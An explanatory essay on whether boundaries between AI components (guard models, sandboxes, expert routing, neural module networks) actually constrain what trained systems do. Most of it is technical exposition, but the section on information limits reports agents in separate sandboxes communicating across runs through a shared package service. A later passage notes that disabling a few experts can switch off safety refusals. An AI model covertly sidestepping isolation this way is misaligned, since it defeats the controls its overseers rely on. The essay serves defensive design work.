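# Do architectural separations in AI systems constrain what the systems learn to do?

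## What a boundary between components can restrict

Many AI systems consist of several parts with different jobs. A company may use a second model, called a guard, to read its chatbot's answers and block the dangerous ones. A game-playing program may use a network to predict the result of each move and a search procedure to pick a move from those predictions. Engineers divide systems this way partly because small parts are easier to build, test and replace. Often they also expect the division to limit what the whole system can do. For example, a chatbot cannot send an answer that the guard has blocked, and a part that never receives a customer's address cannot repeat it.

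A module is a part of the system with its own inputs and outputs, and usually its own weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). A boundary is a design feature that limits what passes between two modules, and a channel is a link that carries information from one module to another. Engineers design the modules and boundaries, but training sets the weights and can give the modules uses that the design doesn't specify.

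### How a network learns

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as the label "dog". What it computes depends on its weights, which usually start out as random numbers. To train it, an engineer chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the output lies from the desired one. Each training step then has two halves. The forward pass sends an example through the network and computes the loss. The backward pass works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, and gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write the rule as

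θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ ∇L(θₜ)

where θₜ stands for all the weights after t steps, L for the loss, ∇L for the gradient and ηₜ for the size of the step.

A network with a single weight w outputs w·x for an input x. If the desired output is 6x, then with x = 1 and the loss ½(w − 6)², the slope of the loss is w − 6. Training from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1 moves w to 0.6, then 1.14, then about 1.63, and so on towards 6.

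Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can write down the right output in advance. The learner, or agent, repeatedly observes its situation, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent's weights to raise the expected sum of future rewards, where each reward is usually multiplied by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29.

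Language models first learn to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers then often add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many models work through the problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Training still changes the chain of thought when the grader scores only the answer, because the same weights produce both. This is an example of optimization pressure, the tendency of training to favor any change that improves the score, whether or not developers intended it.

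The designer of a system with several modules has to decide which modules learn from which score. Joint training adjusts several modules together to lower one shared loss or raise one shared reward. Duan and Príncipe (2021), in *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation*, describe the standard version, in which both the forward and the backward pass run through the whole system. They also survey modular training, which gives each module its own objective and sends no error signal between modules. A third option is to freeze a module, so its weights or rules stay fixed while the rest of the system learns.

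### Information, learning and action

A boundary between components can restrict what information passes between them, which weights a given training signal updates, or which outputs take effect. People often call all three "separation", but a system can have any one without the others.

A boundary between components can limit the information that one of them receives. For example, a hospital could strip patients' names from its records before a summary-writing module reads them. Such a limit is much harder to draw inside a single language model, which reads everything as one stream of tokens. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by Earlence Fernandes, Somesh Jha and other security researchers, if a private email and a public web page go into a model together, the only safe assumption at present is that the output may contain something of both. The output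 then has to carry the security labels of both sources. After a few such steps, every piece of text carries every label, and the labels no longer help anyone decide what may go where.

A boundary can limit learning more finely than freezing a module does, because it can block one training signal while another may still get through. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided a layer of an image classifier into modules and, for each image, left only the module with the strongest response switched on. Within that layer, the classification loss therefore changed only that module's weights. But a second loss, which favored confident choices of module and balanced use of all of them, was computed from the responses before the selection, so its signal reached the unselected modules too.

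Limits on action apply after a module has produced its output. In computer security, a reference monitor is a program that checks each requested action against a written policy and permits or rejects it. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) recommends that designers of language-model agents adopt two old security rules. Least privilege gives a component only the permissions its task needs, and complete mediation requires every request to be checked.

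Restricting what passes between components does not change what a model knows or how it learns. For example, a payment system might refuse any transfer above €1,000, but a model that uses it can still read every account and keep requesting €1,200. If training rewards completed payments, it favors splitting the sum into two transfers of €600, both of which the system allows.

### How many bits can cross

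Information theory gives a firm ceiling on what a channel can carry. Let X be what the sending module has read, Z the message that it passes on, and Y whatever the receiving module produces. If X reaches Y only through Z, then

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ H(Z)

H(Z) is the entropy of the message Z, the average uncertainty about which message will come. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Entropy is highest when all possible messages are equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of their number. I(X;Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the number of bits by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. I(X;Z) is the same quantity for X and the message.

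The left-hand inequality is the data processing inequality. It holds because Y depends on X only through Z, so Z and Y together carry no more information about X than Z does alone, and Y alone carries no more than the two together. The right-hand inequality holds because I(X;Z) equals H(Z) minus the uncertainty about Z that remains once X is known, and that remaining uncertainty cannot be negative.

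A roll of a fair die illustrates the inequality. The roll X has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. The message Z contains only whether the roll was odd or even, which is 1 bit. The receiving module can then identify the roll with a probability of at most one in three, however powerful it is, because three rolls fit each message. Without the message, the probability would be one in six.

An 8-token message from a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can take 50,000⁸ possible forms, so it can carry at most 8 × log₂ 50,000, or about 125 bits. Ordinary text carries much less, because readers can partly predict it. A thousand such messages could carry up to 125,000 bits in total, enough to encode several pages of plain text.

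The inequality depends heavily on the condition "only through Z". A chain of thought in an ordinary language model does not meet this condition, because the question is still in the model's context while it writes the answer. Shared infrastructure can also break the condition. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents worked in separate sandboxes, environments meant to isolate them from one another. All the sandboxes could reach the same service for fetching software packages, and the agents used it to communicate across runs. A count of the bits on the intended channels would have missed this communication.

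The ceiling also doesn't restrict what the bits mean. One bit can encode whether a die came up odd, whether a patient has cancer, or whether a supervisor is watching. Fewer bits are needed when the receiver already has most of the information. If the receiving module holds two long documents, for example, one bit can identify which of them the sender is reading. A narrow channel therefore protects well against copying a large file but poorly against leaking a single fact. A boundary also does not necessarily remove any information that matters. Processing data may or may not lose information, according to Xie's lecture notes for an information theory course at Duke University.

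### Why joint training leaves roles open

Two modules that each hold one number are enough to show how a labeled part can end up with the wrong job. The first multiplies its input by a, the second multiplies the result by b, and the output is

ŷ = b·(a·x)

The desired output is again 6x. The designer intends the first module to double its input and the second to triple it, but any multipliers a and b with a·b = 6 fit the data perfectly. The first module may settle at 0.5 and the second at 12, and no test of the final output will reveal that the module meant to double its input halves it instead. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) uses the same two-weight model to illustrate that multiplying one weight by any positive number and dividing the other by it leaves both the outputs and the loss unchanged.

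Where training ends depends on where it starts. With the loss ½(ab − 6)², the slope for a is b(ab − 6) and the slope for b is a(ab − 6). When the steps are very small, a² and b² change at the same rate, so a² − b² stays constant. Zhao and colleagues review the general form of this result, a conserved "imbalance" between neighboring layers of linear networks. For the two-number system, this conservation gives the following outcomes.

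| Start (a, b) | a² − b² | End (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2.45, 2.45 |
| 0, 2.24 | −5 | 2, 3 |
| 0, 11.99 | −143.75 | 0.5, 12 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | −2.45, −2.45 |

Only the second start produces the designer's division of labor, and only by luck. Larger steps do not help. The survey cites experiments in which high learning rates shrank the imbalance. The same effect here would pull the two numbers towards 2.45 each.

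Real networks have more of this freedom. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) studies networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Training can drift in directions that change these networks' internal scales but not the function they compute. Zhao and colleagues show that in a two-layer linear network, the first layer can multiply its output by any invertible matrix, provided that the second layer reverses it. Neurons can also swap positions, along with their weights, without changing the function. A limit on bits doesn't prevent any of these changes, because a reversible transformation leaves the mutual information unchanged.

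Freezing the second module at b = 3 removes the freedom, because only a can change and only a = 2 gives zero loss. From a = 0 with a step size of 0.1, training moves a to 1.8, then 1.98, then 1.998. A separate loss that compares the first module's output with 2x would also make a = 2 the only solution. Freezing b leads to the intended a only if b has the right value. With b frozen at 12, training moves a to 0.5 just as reliably. The frozen module must also be specific enough to rule out other solutions. If it computes 3·|z| and the target is 6·|x|, a = −2 fits as well as a = 2. Fixed rules can leave the meaning of their inputs open in the same way.

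Glasmachers (2017) argued in *Limits of End-to-End Learning* that in a system with modules for vision, memory or planning, each module's role "is only suggested by the pre-defined network structure". Joint training may find a solution in which the modules do not take on the roles the designer intended, and it is hard to check whether they have because the inside of a large network is difficult to read.

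A boundary can strongly influence how components divide the work without determining it. The toy system is an extreme case because its data don't distinguish doubling from tripling, and many tasks have more structure. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports tests on a task that combined four nonlinear functions, using a network of four modules followed by three fully connected layers. When the modules were five layers deep, each learned one of the four functions in full, up to a linear scaling. When they were very shallow, the later layers sometimes took over part of the work. So the wiring did steer the division of labor there, and the undetermined scaling was much like the choice between 2 and 0.5.

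### Two expectations

Security engineers tend to expect that separating components enforces what training only encourages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that an agent's designers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce rules outside it, just as an operating system does not rely on the good behavior of the programs it runs. One reason is that attackers kept getting past defenses trained into image classifiers and have kept getting past those trained into language models. Another is that people can read an explicit policy and check it against a specification. If they tighten the policy, everything it used to forbid stays forbidden, which retraining a model does not guarantee.

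*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the administrative rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. It argues that if the model cannot be the boundary, designers must build one around the model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the alternatives as placing the security mechanism outside the agent or training the agent to do the security work itself.

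Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, extends the idea beyond engineering and argues that whatever judges an AI system must be structurally outside it. Sawaf holds that self-assessment can be reliable if the assessor is trivially independent of what it measures, as a thermostat is of a room, or if its failures are independent of the system's failures. A model that judges itself meets neither condition, because when the model drifts, its judgment drifts too. Sawaf reports no experiments and argues from the examples of courts, auditors and drug regulators. The condition about independent failures is the useful one for engineers because they can test it.

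The security argument is strongest when ordinary, non-learned code enforces the rules. It is much weaker when the guard is itself a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that such a guard is probabilistic, has no precise specification and can itself be attacked. Even a perfect enforcer only enforces the policy it is given, and turning a user's loose request into a correct policy remains an unsolved problem. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites an industry analysis which found that separation breaks down in practice when agents can route approvals through one another.

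Beren Millidge's essay *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) starts from a fully separated agent. A world model predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function ranks them, and a planner searches for the best plan. Any of the three can be replaced without changing the others, but this flexibility requires a lot of computation. With five possible actions per step, an exhaustive search ten steps ahead has to compare 5¹⁰ sequences, nearly ten million, each time the agent moves. A policy network picks an action directly, in one forward pass. But a policy trained on one reward may do very badly under another, because the goal has become part of the weights that choose the actions. If the world model also learns from the reward, it keeps only the information that matters for that reward.

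Mixing components is more efficient than keeping them separate, and training blurs the boundaries between them. The essay treats separation as a matter of degree, placing full separation at one end of a trade-off and both humans and powerful AI systems somewhere along it. It offers no measurements and does not say how steep the trade-off is.

Results from image recognition suggest that training a network's modules separately can reduce accuracy only slightly. Duan and Príncipe list a network that reached 67.6% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, when its three-layer modules were trained separately, and 67.9% when they were trained jointly. Another network scored slightly higher when trained as two separate halves (70.8%) than when trained jointly (69.7%). These modules all served one fixed task, so the figures do not measure how much performance is lost by keeping goals and knowledge apart.

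Joint training can be less efficient than training components separately. Glasmachers chained small modules that each had to copy one of ten symbols through a four-unit bottleneck. One module learned easily, but each additional module multiplied the training effort roughly tenfold. With five modules, eight of ten runs failed to learn the task within a limit of a billion gradient computations. These were tiny, plain chains from 2017, and engineers have long since trained far deeper networks end to end. Still, the efficiency of joint training needs to be measured case by case.

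The two expectations conflict over a boundary between two learned modules, such as a chatbot and its guard, but not over a payment limit in ordinary code, which training cannot rewrite. While the guard stays frozen, the chatbot's training can at most find answers that the guard misses. If both learn from one shared reward, training changes the guard's weights too, and the problem with a and b returns. For example, if the reward counts only the harmful answers that get past the guard, a careful chatbot with a guard that blocks nothing scores the same as a reckless chatbot with a strict guard.

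## Whether separately wired networks divide the work

The two multipliers a and b could divide the work in any way, because nothing in the data distinguished doubling from tripling. A fairer test uses a task with two natural halves, where each module receives the input for one half and only a few connections run between the modules. If separate wiring is enough to make modules divide the work, they should divide it in this test.

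The test involves two easily confused properties. Structural modularity is how sparsely the parts of a network are connected to each other, which researchers can calculate from the wiring diagram. Functional specialization is how far each part does a distinct share of the work, which they have to measure while the network is running.

### Two digits and one bit

Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman of Imperial College London set up such a test in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021). They used two recurrent networks of 100 neurons each. The neurons in a recurrent network feed their activity back into one another over several time steps. Each network received an image of one handwritten digit. Together they had to name the first digit if both digits were odd or both were even, and the second digit otherwise. For a 0 and a 3, the right answer is 3.

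The modules can divide this task between them. Each recognizes its own digit and sends the other module one bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even, which is enough to determine which digit is the answer. Each module has its own output, and the system uses the output with the largest value, so the module with the wrong digit only has to keep its output small.

Inside a module, every neuron connects to every other. Between the modules, only a fraction p of the possible links exists, the same in each direction. The standard measure of structural modularity, Q, is the share of all links that lie inside modules, minus the share that would lie there if someone rewired the network at random. Two modules of n neurons have 2n² internal links and 2pn² cross-links, so the internal share is 1/(1 + p). Random rewiring would leave half of the links inside. This gives

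Q = 1/(1 + p) − ½ = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p)

With 100 neurons per module, there are 10,000 possible links in each direction.

| p | Links each way | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 1,800 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.4999 |

Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways. First, they froze the trained network and trained a new readout, with a narrow bottleneck, to identify each digit from a single module's activity. If the module has specialized, the readout can identify that module's own digit but not the other. Second, they used masks that switch off weights to find which weights the network needed to recognize each digit, and checked which module those weights were in. Third, they compared a module's activity across inputs that shared one digit and differed in the other. A specialized module's activity should change little when only the other module's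 digit changes.

Two of the three measures rose only when Q passed about 0.49, which means fewer than about 100 links out of 10,000 in each direction. At Q = 0.35 there was little or no specialization.

The scale of Q explains part of this. Q compares the number of cross-links with the number of internal links, but the task depends on how much information can cross. A hundred links can each carry a number at every time step, and the task needs only one bit. A network with Q = 0.49 therefore scores as almost completely divided, even though its modules can exchange far more information than the task requires, and nothing in the loss discourages them from doing so.

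Béna and Goodman (2025) revised the experiment for *Nature Communications*, under the same title. They shrank the modules to 25 neurons, enough to solve the task without much spare capacity. They also replaced the weight masks with an ablation test, in which they train a readout to name the digits from both modules' activity, then switch one module off and measure the drop in accuracy. The main result held. Even above Q = 0.4 (here, fewer than about 70 of 625 possible links each way), the networks specialized only weakly, and all three measures rose steeply only when Q was close to its maximum.

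The winner-take-all output makes this result more striking. The loss depends only on the module with the larger output, so the other module receives a training signal only through the cross-links. The modules still overlapped, even though the design restricted learning as well as information. Often one module ended up making all the decisions, which requires it to receive the other module's whole digit, about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), where the neat solution needs only 1 bit. Béna and Goodman point out that this could also be called a division of labor, with one module supplying context and the other deciding, although their measures do not register it. That division would differ from the one the designer intended.

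Modules specialized most reliably when resources were scarce. Smaller modules and fewer cross-links both increased specialization. When each module received only its own digit, the number of cross-links was the main factor. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered more, and the modules specialized once each was too small to recognize two digits alone. Replacing the two competing outputs with a shared readout also increased specialization. The modules did not specialize when the two digits were often equal, because recognizing one then revealed a lot about the other.

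Specialization also changed from one time step to the next. In some runs, Béna and Goodman let the modules exchange signals only at chosen steps. Until the first exchange, a module's only information about the other digit is what its own digit reveals, so it can only specialize in its own. With many cross-links, specialization collapsed at the first exchange. When the images were noisy, so that every step brought new evidence, it kept falling afterwards. When one digit appeared later than the other, the module that had not yet received its digit began to specialize in the other module's.

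These are tiny networks on a toy task, and Béna and Goodman say that Q may not be the best measure of structure. They also tested only the two wired modules, so they would have missed a specialized group of neurons that spans both. One clear counterexample still shows that sparse wiring doesn't guarantee specialization, but not how often larger systems fail to specialize. In the experiment with four nonlinear functions described earlier, modules five layers deep did each specialize in one function. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of linear modules, likewise concludes that the design of such a system guarantees that its modules can be combined, but not that they specialize.

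### Known rules and learned routing

In Béna and Goodman's networks, accuracy rose with the number of cross-links, so training favored sharing information over specializing. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, studied tasks where specialization does improve performance and asked whether networks learn to specialize when trained on them.

Mittal and colleagues generated data from a known set of rules. In the simplest version, each example had two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label indicating which rule applied. Each rule was a different weighted sum of the two numbers, such as 2x₁ − x₂ or x₁ + 3x₂. Other versions used rules suited to attention and to recurrent networks. The number of rules ranged from 2 to 32, and every modular system had as many modules as rules, so each module could be matched to its own rule. The researchers trained about 20,000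 models of four kinds, with roughly equal numbers of weights.

| System | What sets each module's share of the output |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing: there is one large network |
| Modular | Each module's own confidence, based on the numbers and the rule label |
| Modular-op | A router that receives only the rule label |
| GT-Modular | The rule label itself, with one module per rule |

The perfectly specialized system, GT-Modular, performed best in most comparisons. The ordinary modular system generally outperformed the monolithic one, but often only slightly, and when there were few rules the monolithic network did about as well or sometimes better. The gap between learned and perfect specialization widened as the number of rules grew.

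A lack of capacity does not explain the gap. Mittal and colleagues prove that, given enough capacity, the modular system can compute anything that GT-Modular can, and the monolithic network can compute anything that either of them can. The perfect solution was available to all of them, but gradient descent on the task loss did not find it. Modular-op's router cannot see the two numbers, so it cannot base its choice on irrelevant details, but this restriction reduced the problem only slightly.

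To see what went wrong, they measured two different failures. Collapse means that some modules go unused. For R equally common rules and R modules, one version of the measure is 1 minus R times the usage share of the least-used module. Poor specialization means that knowing the rule tells an observer little about which module will respond. The inverse mutual information expresses this as

1 − I(M;C) / log R

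where M is the module, C is the rule and I(M;C) is the mutual information between them. Four rules and four modules show how the measures differ.

| Routing | Collapse | Inverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 0 | 0 |
| All modules share every rule equally | 0 | 1 |
| One module idle, another covering two rules | 1 | 0.25 |

The 0.25 comes from the modules' usage shares of ¼, ¼, ½ and 0, which have an entropy of 1.5 bits out of a possible 2. The table also shows that a system can use all its modules equally and have no specialization.

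Both learned systems specialized better than random routing but remained far from the perfect system. Collapse and poor specialization both got worse as the number of rules grew. Limits in the study probably exaggerate the failure. Mittal and colleagues trained every model with generic, untuned settings. Their routers blended the outputs of all modules instead of selecting a few, and the loss included no term to spread the work more evenly. The researchers suggest adding such a term as a remedy, and developers of large language models commonly use one.

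### Experts in language models

In a mixture-of-experts language model, many layers contain a set of sub-networks called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, for example, uses 4 of 32 experts in each layer. This design saves computation because each token uses only a fraction of the model's weights. Without correction, the router tends to overuse a few experts during training, so developers usually add a load-balancing loss that penalizes uneven use.

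Two papers from 2026 looked for experts that specialize in subjects such as medicine or law, as the name suggests they might, and found none. The papers differ on what the experts do instead.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, ran three open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine domains such as mathematics, biomedicine and the humanities. For every layer and domain, they averaged the weight the router gave each expert and listed the top experts. They measured the overlap between two domains' lists by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on either. If two lists of eight share seven experts, the overlap is 7/9, or 0.78. They also calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and approaches 1 when a few receive nearly all of it.

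| Model | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Mean overlap | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64, plus 2 always active | 6 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The routers favored nearly the same experts whether the question concerned algebra or history. Wang and colleagues call the most consistent of these experts a "standing committee". Its members rank among the top experts in more than 80% of the domains, and their average rank is high and varies little. In the nine layers that the paper highlights, committees of two to five experts took between 29.7% and 70.5% of the routing weight. Four of the 64 experts in one DeepSeek layer took the highest share. They would take about 6% if the router used all experts equally. After looking at individual tokens, Wang and colleagues suggest that the committee handles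 sentence structure and reasoning words such as "which" and "suppose", while other experts supply specialist knowledge.

Wang and colleagues also switched the committee off in one DeepSeek layer at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%. The effect is large, but they acknowledge that they did not compare it with switching off random experts or experts used equally often. The scores are also well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This looks more like damage to the model's ability to produce a usable answer than the loss of a particular reasoning skill.

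The overlap figures have a further problem. By default, Wang and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice test, that token may well be the same piece of formatting in every subject, and the same token tends to go to similar experts.

Their own check on ordinary web text partly answers this worry and partly strengthens it. On 1,000 passages in ten languages, DeepSeek-V2-Lite again had small committees, each with one to four members and between 12% and 66% of the routing weight. But the members were often different, and in six of the 14 layers for which they list committees on both kinds of text, the two committees have no member in common. In layer 11, for example, the committee is experts 28, 43 and 54 on the test questions but only expert 16 on the web text. Routing is thus concentrated in both settings, but the claim that the same experts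 serve every domain holds mainly among the subjects of one test.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that experts specialize in scattered collections of narrow categories rather than in single coherent domains. They call this superposed specialization. One expert in their study responded both to "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and to "spices and herbs".

Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable concept. The dictionaries had 32,768 features for OLMoE-1B-7B and 131,072 for gpt-oss-20b. For every expert, they picked the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. A language model described each feature in words, and they sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters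 by meaning.

An expert's 20 features would fall into one cluster if they all belonged to one narrow topic, and into about 16.6 clusters on average if they were unrelated. The measured averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. Experts are therefore more coherent than a random collection of features, but much less coherent than they would be if each covered a single topic.

One cluster is a strict standard for a specialist. Each expert in these models processes about one token in eight, which would correspond to about six of 50 equally common clusters. A broad field such as medicine could easily fill six clusters. Eleven is still well above six, so the conclusion stands, but the evidence for it is weaker than a comparison with one cluster suggests.

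Lasy and colleagues also tested whether a description of an expert could be used to predict when it is active. They wrote each description from the best 45 features, and a second language model used it to predict whether the expert would be active in a new passage. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of "active" predictions that are right with the share of active passages found. The descriptions scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. Lists of the tokens that most often reach each expert scored 0.30 and 0.34, and always answering "active" would score 0.26. The descriptions therefore capture some of the routing, but predictions based on them are still often wrong.

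In a separate test, the researchers fed gpt-oss-20b about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal texts and program code. Most experts received tokens from each source roughly in proportion to that source's share of the total. A few received far more tokens from one source than its share would predict.

Training might produce such mixtures for two reasons. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so one expert can serve both with little interference. Load balancing may also contribute, because if a training batch covers only a few domains, using all the experts evenly requires sending tokens from the same domain to different experts. The first reason seems stronger, at least for OLMoE, whose training batches held 4 million tokens each and so probably covered many domains.

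The two papers' findings on domains are compatible. If every expert serves many narrow categories, and those categories occur in all domains, then averages over whole domains will look alike. The findings on concentration are harder to reconcile because both papers studied the same model, OLMoE. Wang and colleagues found that a few experts take most of the weight in each layer, whereas load balancing should spread the tokens fairly evenly. The most likely explanation is that the papers looked at different tokens. Wang and colleagues mostly examined routing at the end of a question, while Lasy and colleagues examined it throughout the text. A router can give most of the weight to a few experts for any one type of token and still use all the experts evenly over a whole document.

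Other researchers have reported experts that look more like specialists. Lasy and colleagues discuss studies in which half of a model's experts were enough to keep most of its coding ability, some experts preferred particular languages, and disabling a small set of experts reliably switched a model's safety refusals on or off. They reply that these results show that an expert takes part in a task, but not what else it does. An expert that often fires on Spanish text may be used mostly for other things. Deleting an expert to remove a capability may therefore work, but it may also remove unrelated capabilities.

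### Training modules to specialize

Developers can reward specialization directly if wiring and routing don't reliably produce it. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* trains recurrent networks with two groups of neurons and penalizes the information that the groups share. One task requires the network to hold two independent items in memory. Even on this task, networks without the penalty developed neurons that responded to a mixture of both items. With the penalty, the two groups took on different jobs, and the networks still performed the task well.

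Modules can also compete, as in the image classifier by Rossigneux and Haroun described earlier, where one module wins each image. The additional loss that steers this competition does not use the image labels. In the main experiment, they divided a layer of 512 neurons into four modules and trained the network on 100 ImageNet classes. They compared it with a plain network and with a "clustered" network, whose training pushed its weights into separate blocks.

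| Network | Accuracy | Information about the class in the choice of module |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.8% | 0.05 bits |
| Clustered | 57.7% | 0.07 bits |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.94 bits |

With four modules, the maximum information is 2 bits. The clustered network repeats Béna and Goodman's result in a different setting, because its wiring became more modular but its modules hardly specialized. Competition lowered accuracy by about as much as clustering did, roughly one percentage point, but produced about 13 times as much information. Under competition, classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, also shared a module about three times as often as chance would predict.

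The cost grows with the number of modules, though more slowly than with the kind of learned router that language models use. The last two columns give the information about the class as a share of its maximum.

| Modules | Accuracy, competition | Accuracy, learned router | Information, competition | Information, learned router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.9% | 57.6% | 46% | 36% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 55.5% | 43% | 38% |
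| 16 | 56.8% | 51.0% | 47% | 33% |

The loss in performance also depends on where the modules are. In the earliest of three candidate layers, competing modules lowered the score by 3.04 points according to the paper's text and 1.64 according to its table. In the two later layers, the network with competing modules did better than the plain one by 0.1 and 0.3 points, although each figure comes from a single training run. Rossigneux and Haroun think that early features are too general to divide up. On two larger architectures, the differences ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.8. Image classifiers of this size can therefore specialize with little loss in performance. The same may not be true of language models, on which Rossigneux and Haroun did not test the method.

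How much specialization the method produces depends on the measure. Rossigneux and Haroun also assigned each class to the module it used most, then switched off each module in turn. In the middle layer, accuracy fell by 22.4 points on the module's own classes and by 11.4 on the rest, a gap of 11.0. They present this as evidence that the modules matter for their classes, but the same test on the plain network, cut into four arbitrary blocks, gave a gap of 10.6. The two networks differed greatly only in the last layer, where the gap was 18.2 points for the modular network and 6.8 for the plain one. So in the middle layer, competition made the choice of module far more informative about the class without making the classes much more dependent on their own module.

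Modules trained to compete also depend on being run the way they were trained. Rossigneux and Haroun trained a control network with the same additional loss but with all modules active, and its responses still became informative about the class. When they then ran it with one module at a time, accuracy fell because no module had been trained to work without the others. The reverse change also lowered accuracy. A network trained with one active module in each of two layers scored 59.4% when run that way and 36.2% with every module active.

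## Modules with assigned jobs and the extra information they pass on

In most of the networks described so far, training determined which module did what. Designers can instead give each module a named job and connect the modules in the order a person would reason. Researchers can then check whether each module's output matches its job. In systems trained only on the final answer, they have found modules that take over one another's work or pass on information that isn't part of their assigned jobs.

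### Programs built from modules

A neural module network answers a question by translating it into a small program and running a learned module for each step. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The find module should pick out every dog in the image, and filter should keep only the black ones. The count module counts each group, and equal compares the two numbers. If the image shows two dogs and only one is black, the counts are 2 and 1, so the sentence is false.

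The steps of such a program can be inspected, and its modules should be reusable. A network that has learned to find dogs and to filter for red things should be able to find a red dog even if it has never seen one. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021), a review of the field, reports that the earliest version had a separate module for each word, so learning to find dogs did not help it find wolves. A later version used a single find module for everything and gave it the relevant words as an input. The module could then apply what it had learned from one word to another, but other words in the question could also influence its output.

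Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured whether the modules did their jobs, a property they called module-wise faithfulness. They used NLVR2, a test in which a model decides whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs. An object detector drew boxes around possible objects, and modules such as find and filter gave each box a probability of belonging to their output. The researchers supplied the right program for every sentence, so errors in translating sentences into programs could not explain poor results. They trained the model only to get the final answer right.

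For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have selected. The faithfulness score is an F1 that compares the modules' boxes with the experts'. The detector sometimes misses an object, so even perfect modules would score only 0.89.

Subramanian and colleagues tried three designs for the count module. The flexible one received the boxes' visual features and probabilities. Another only added up the probabilities. The restricted one had fewer than 300 weights and did not receive the visual features, but it could learn to ignore overlapping boxes.

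| Version | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Plain sum | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Restricted counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Restricted counter, context-free words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Restricted counter, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Restricted counter, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

An ordinary network without modules reached 71.7%, so the flexible version was almost as accurate, though its modules barely did the jobs they were named for. In one example, the find module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet the count module produced the right number, three. Because the flexible counter had direct access to visual information about the objects, there was little pressure during training to improve the modules before it.

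In pretraining, the find and filter modules were first trained on another dataset, where labels showed which boxes they should select. Pretraining and context-free words together raised faithfulness to about half of the possible maximum, but accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower than with the flexible counter. Some of the remaining shortfall comes from difficulty locating objects. In the best version, find scored 0.71 on dogs but only 0.05 on safety pins, and grass and water don't fit neatly in boxes. But these difficulties affected every version, so they don't explain the difference between 0.11 and 0.47.

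### How find takes over filter's job

Suppose an image shows three cars, two of them red, and the sentence is about the number of red cars. The program is count(filter[red](find[car])). At least two ways of dividing the work between the modules give the right answer.

| | Find returns | Filter returns | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 3 cars | 2 red cars | 2 |
| Collapsed | 2 red cars | the same 2 | 2 |

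These give the same loss, just as 2 × 3 and 0.5 × 12 did. The collapsed version is possible because modern language networks represent each word partly based on its neighbors, so the representation of "car" in "red car" already contains some information about "red" that the find module can use. Sentences that mention cars without a color don't expose the problem either, because find then receives no information about "red" and can return all three cars.

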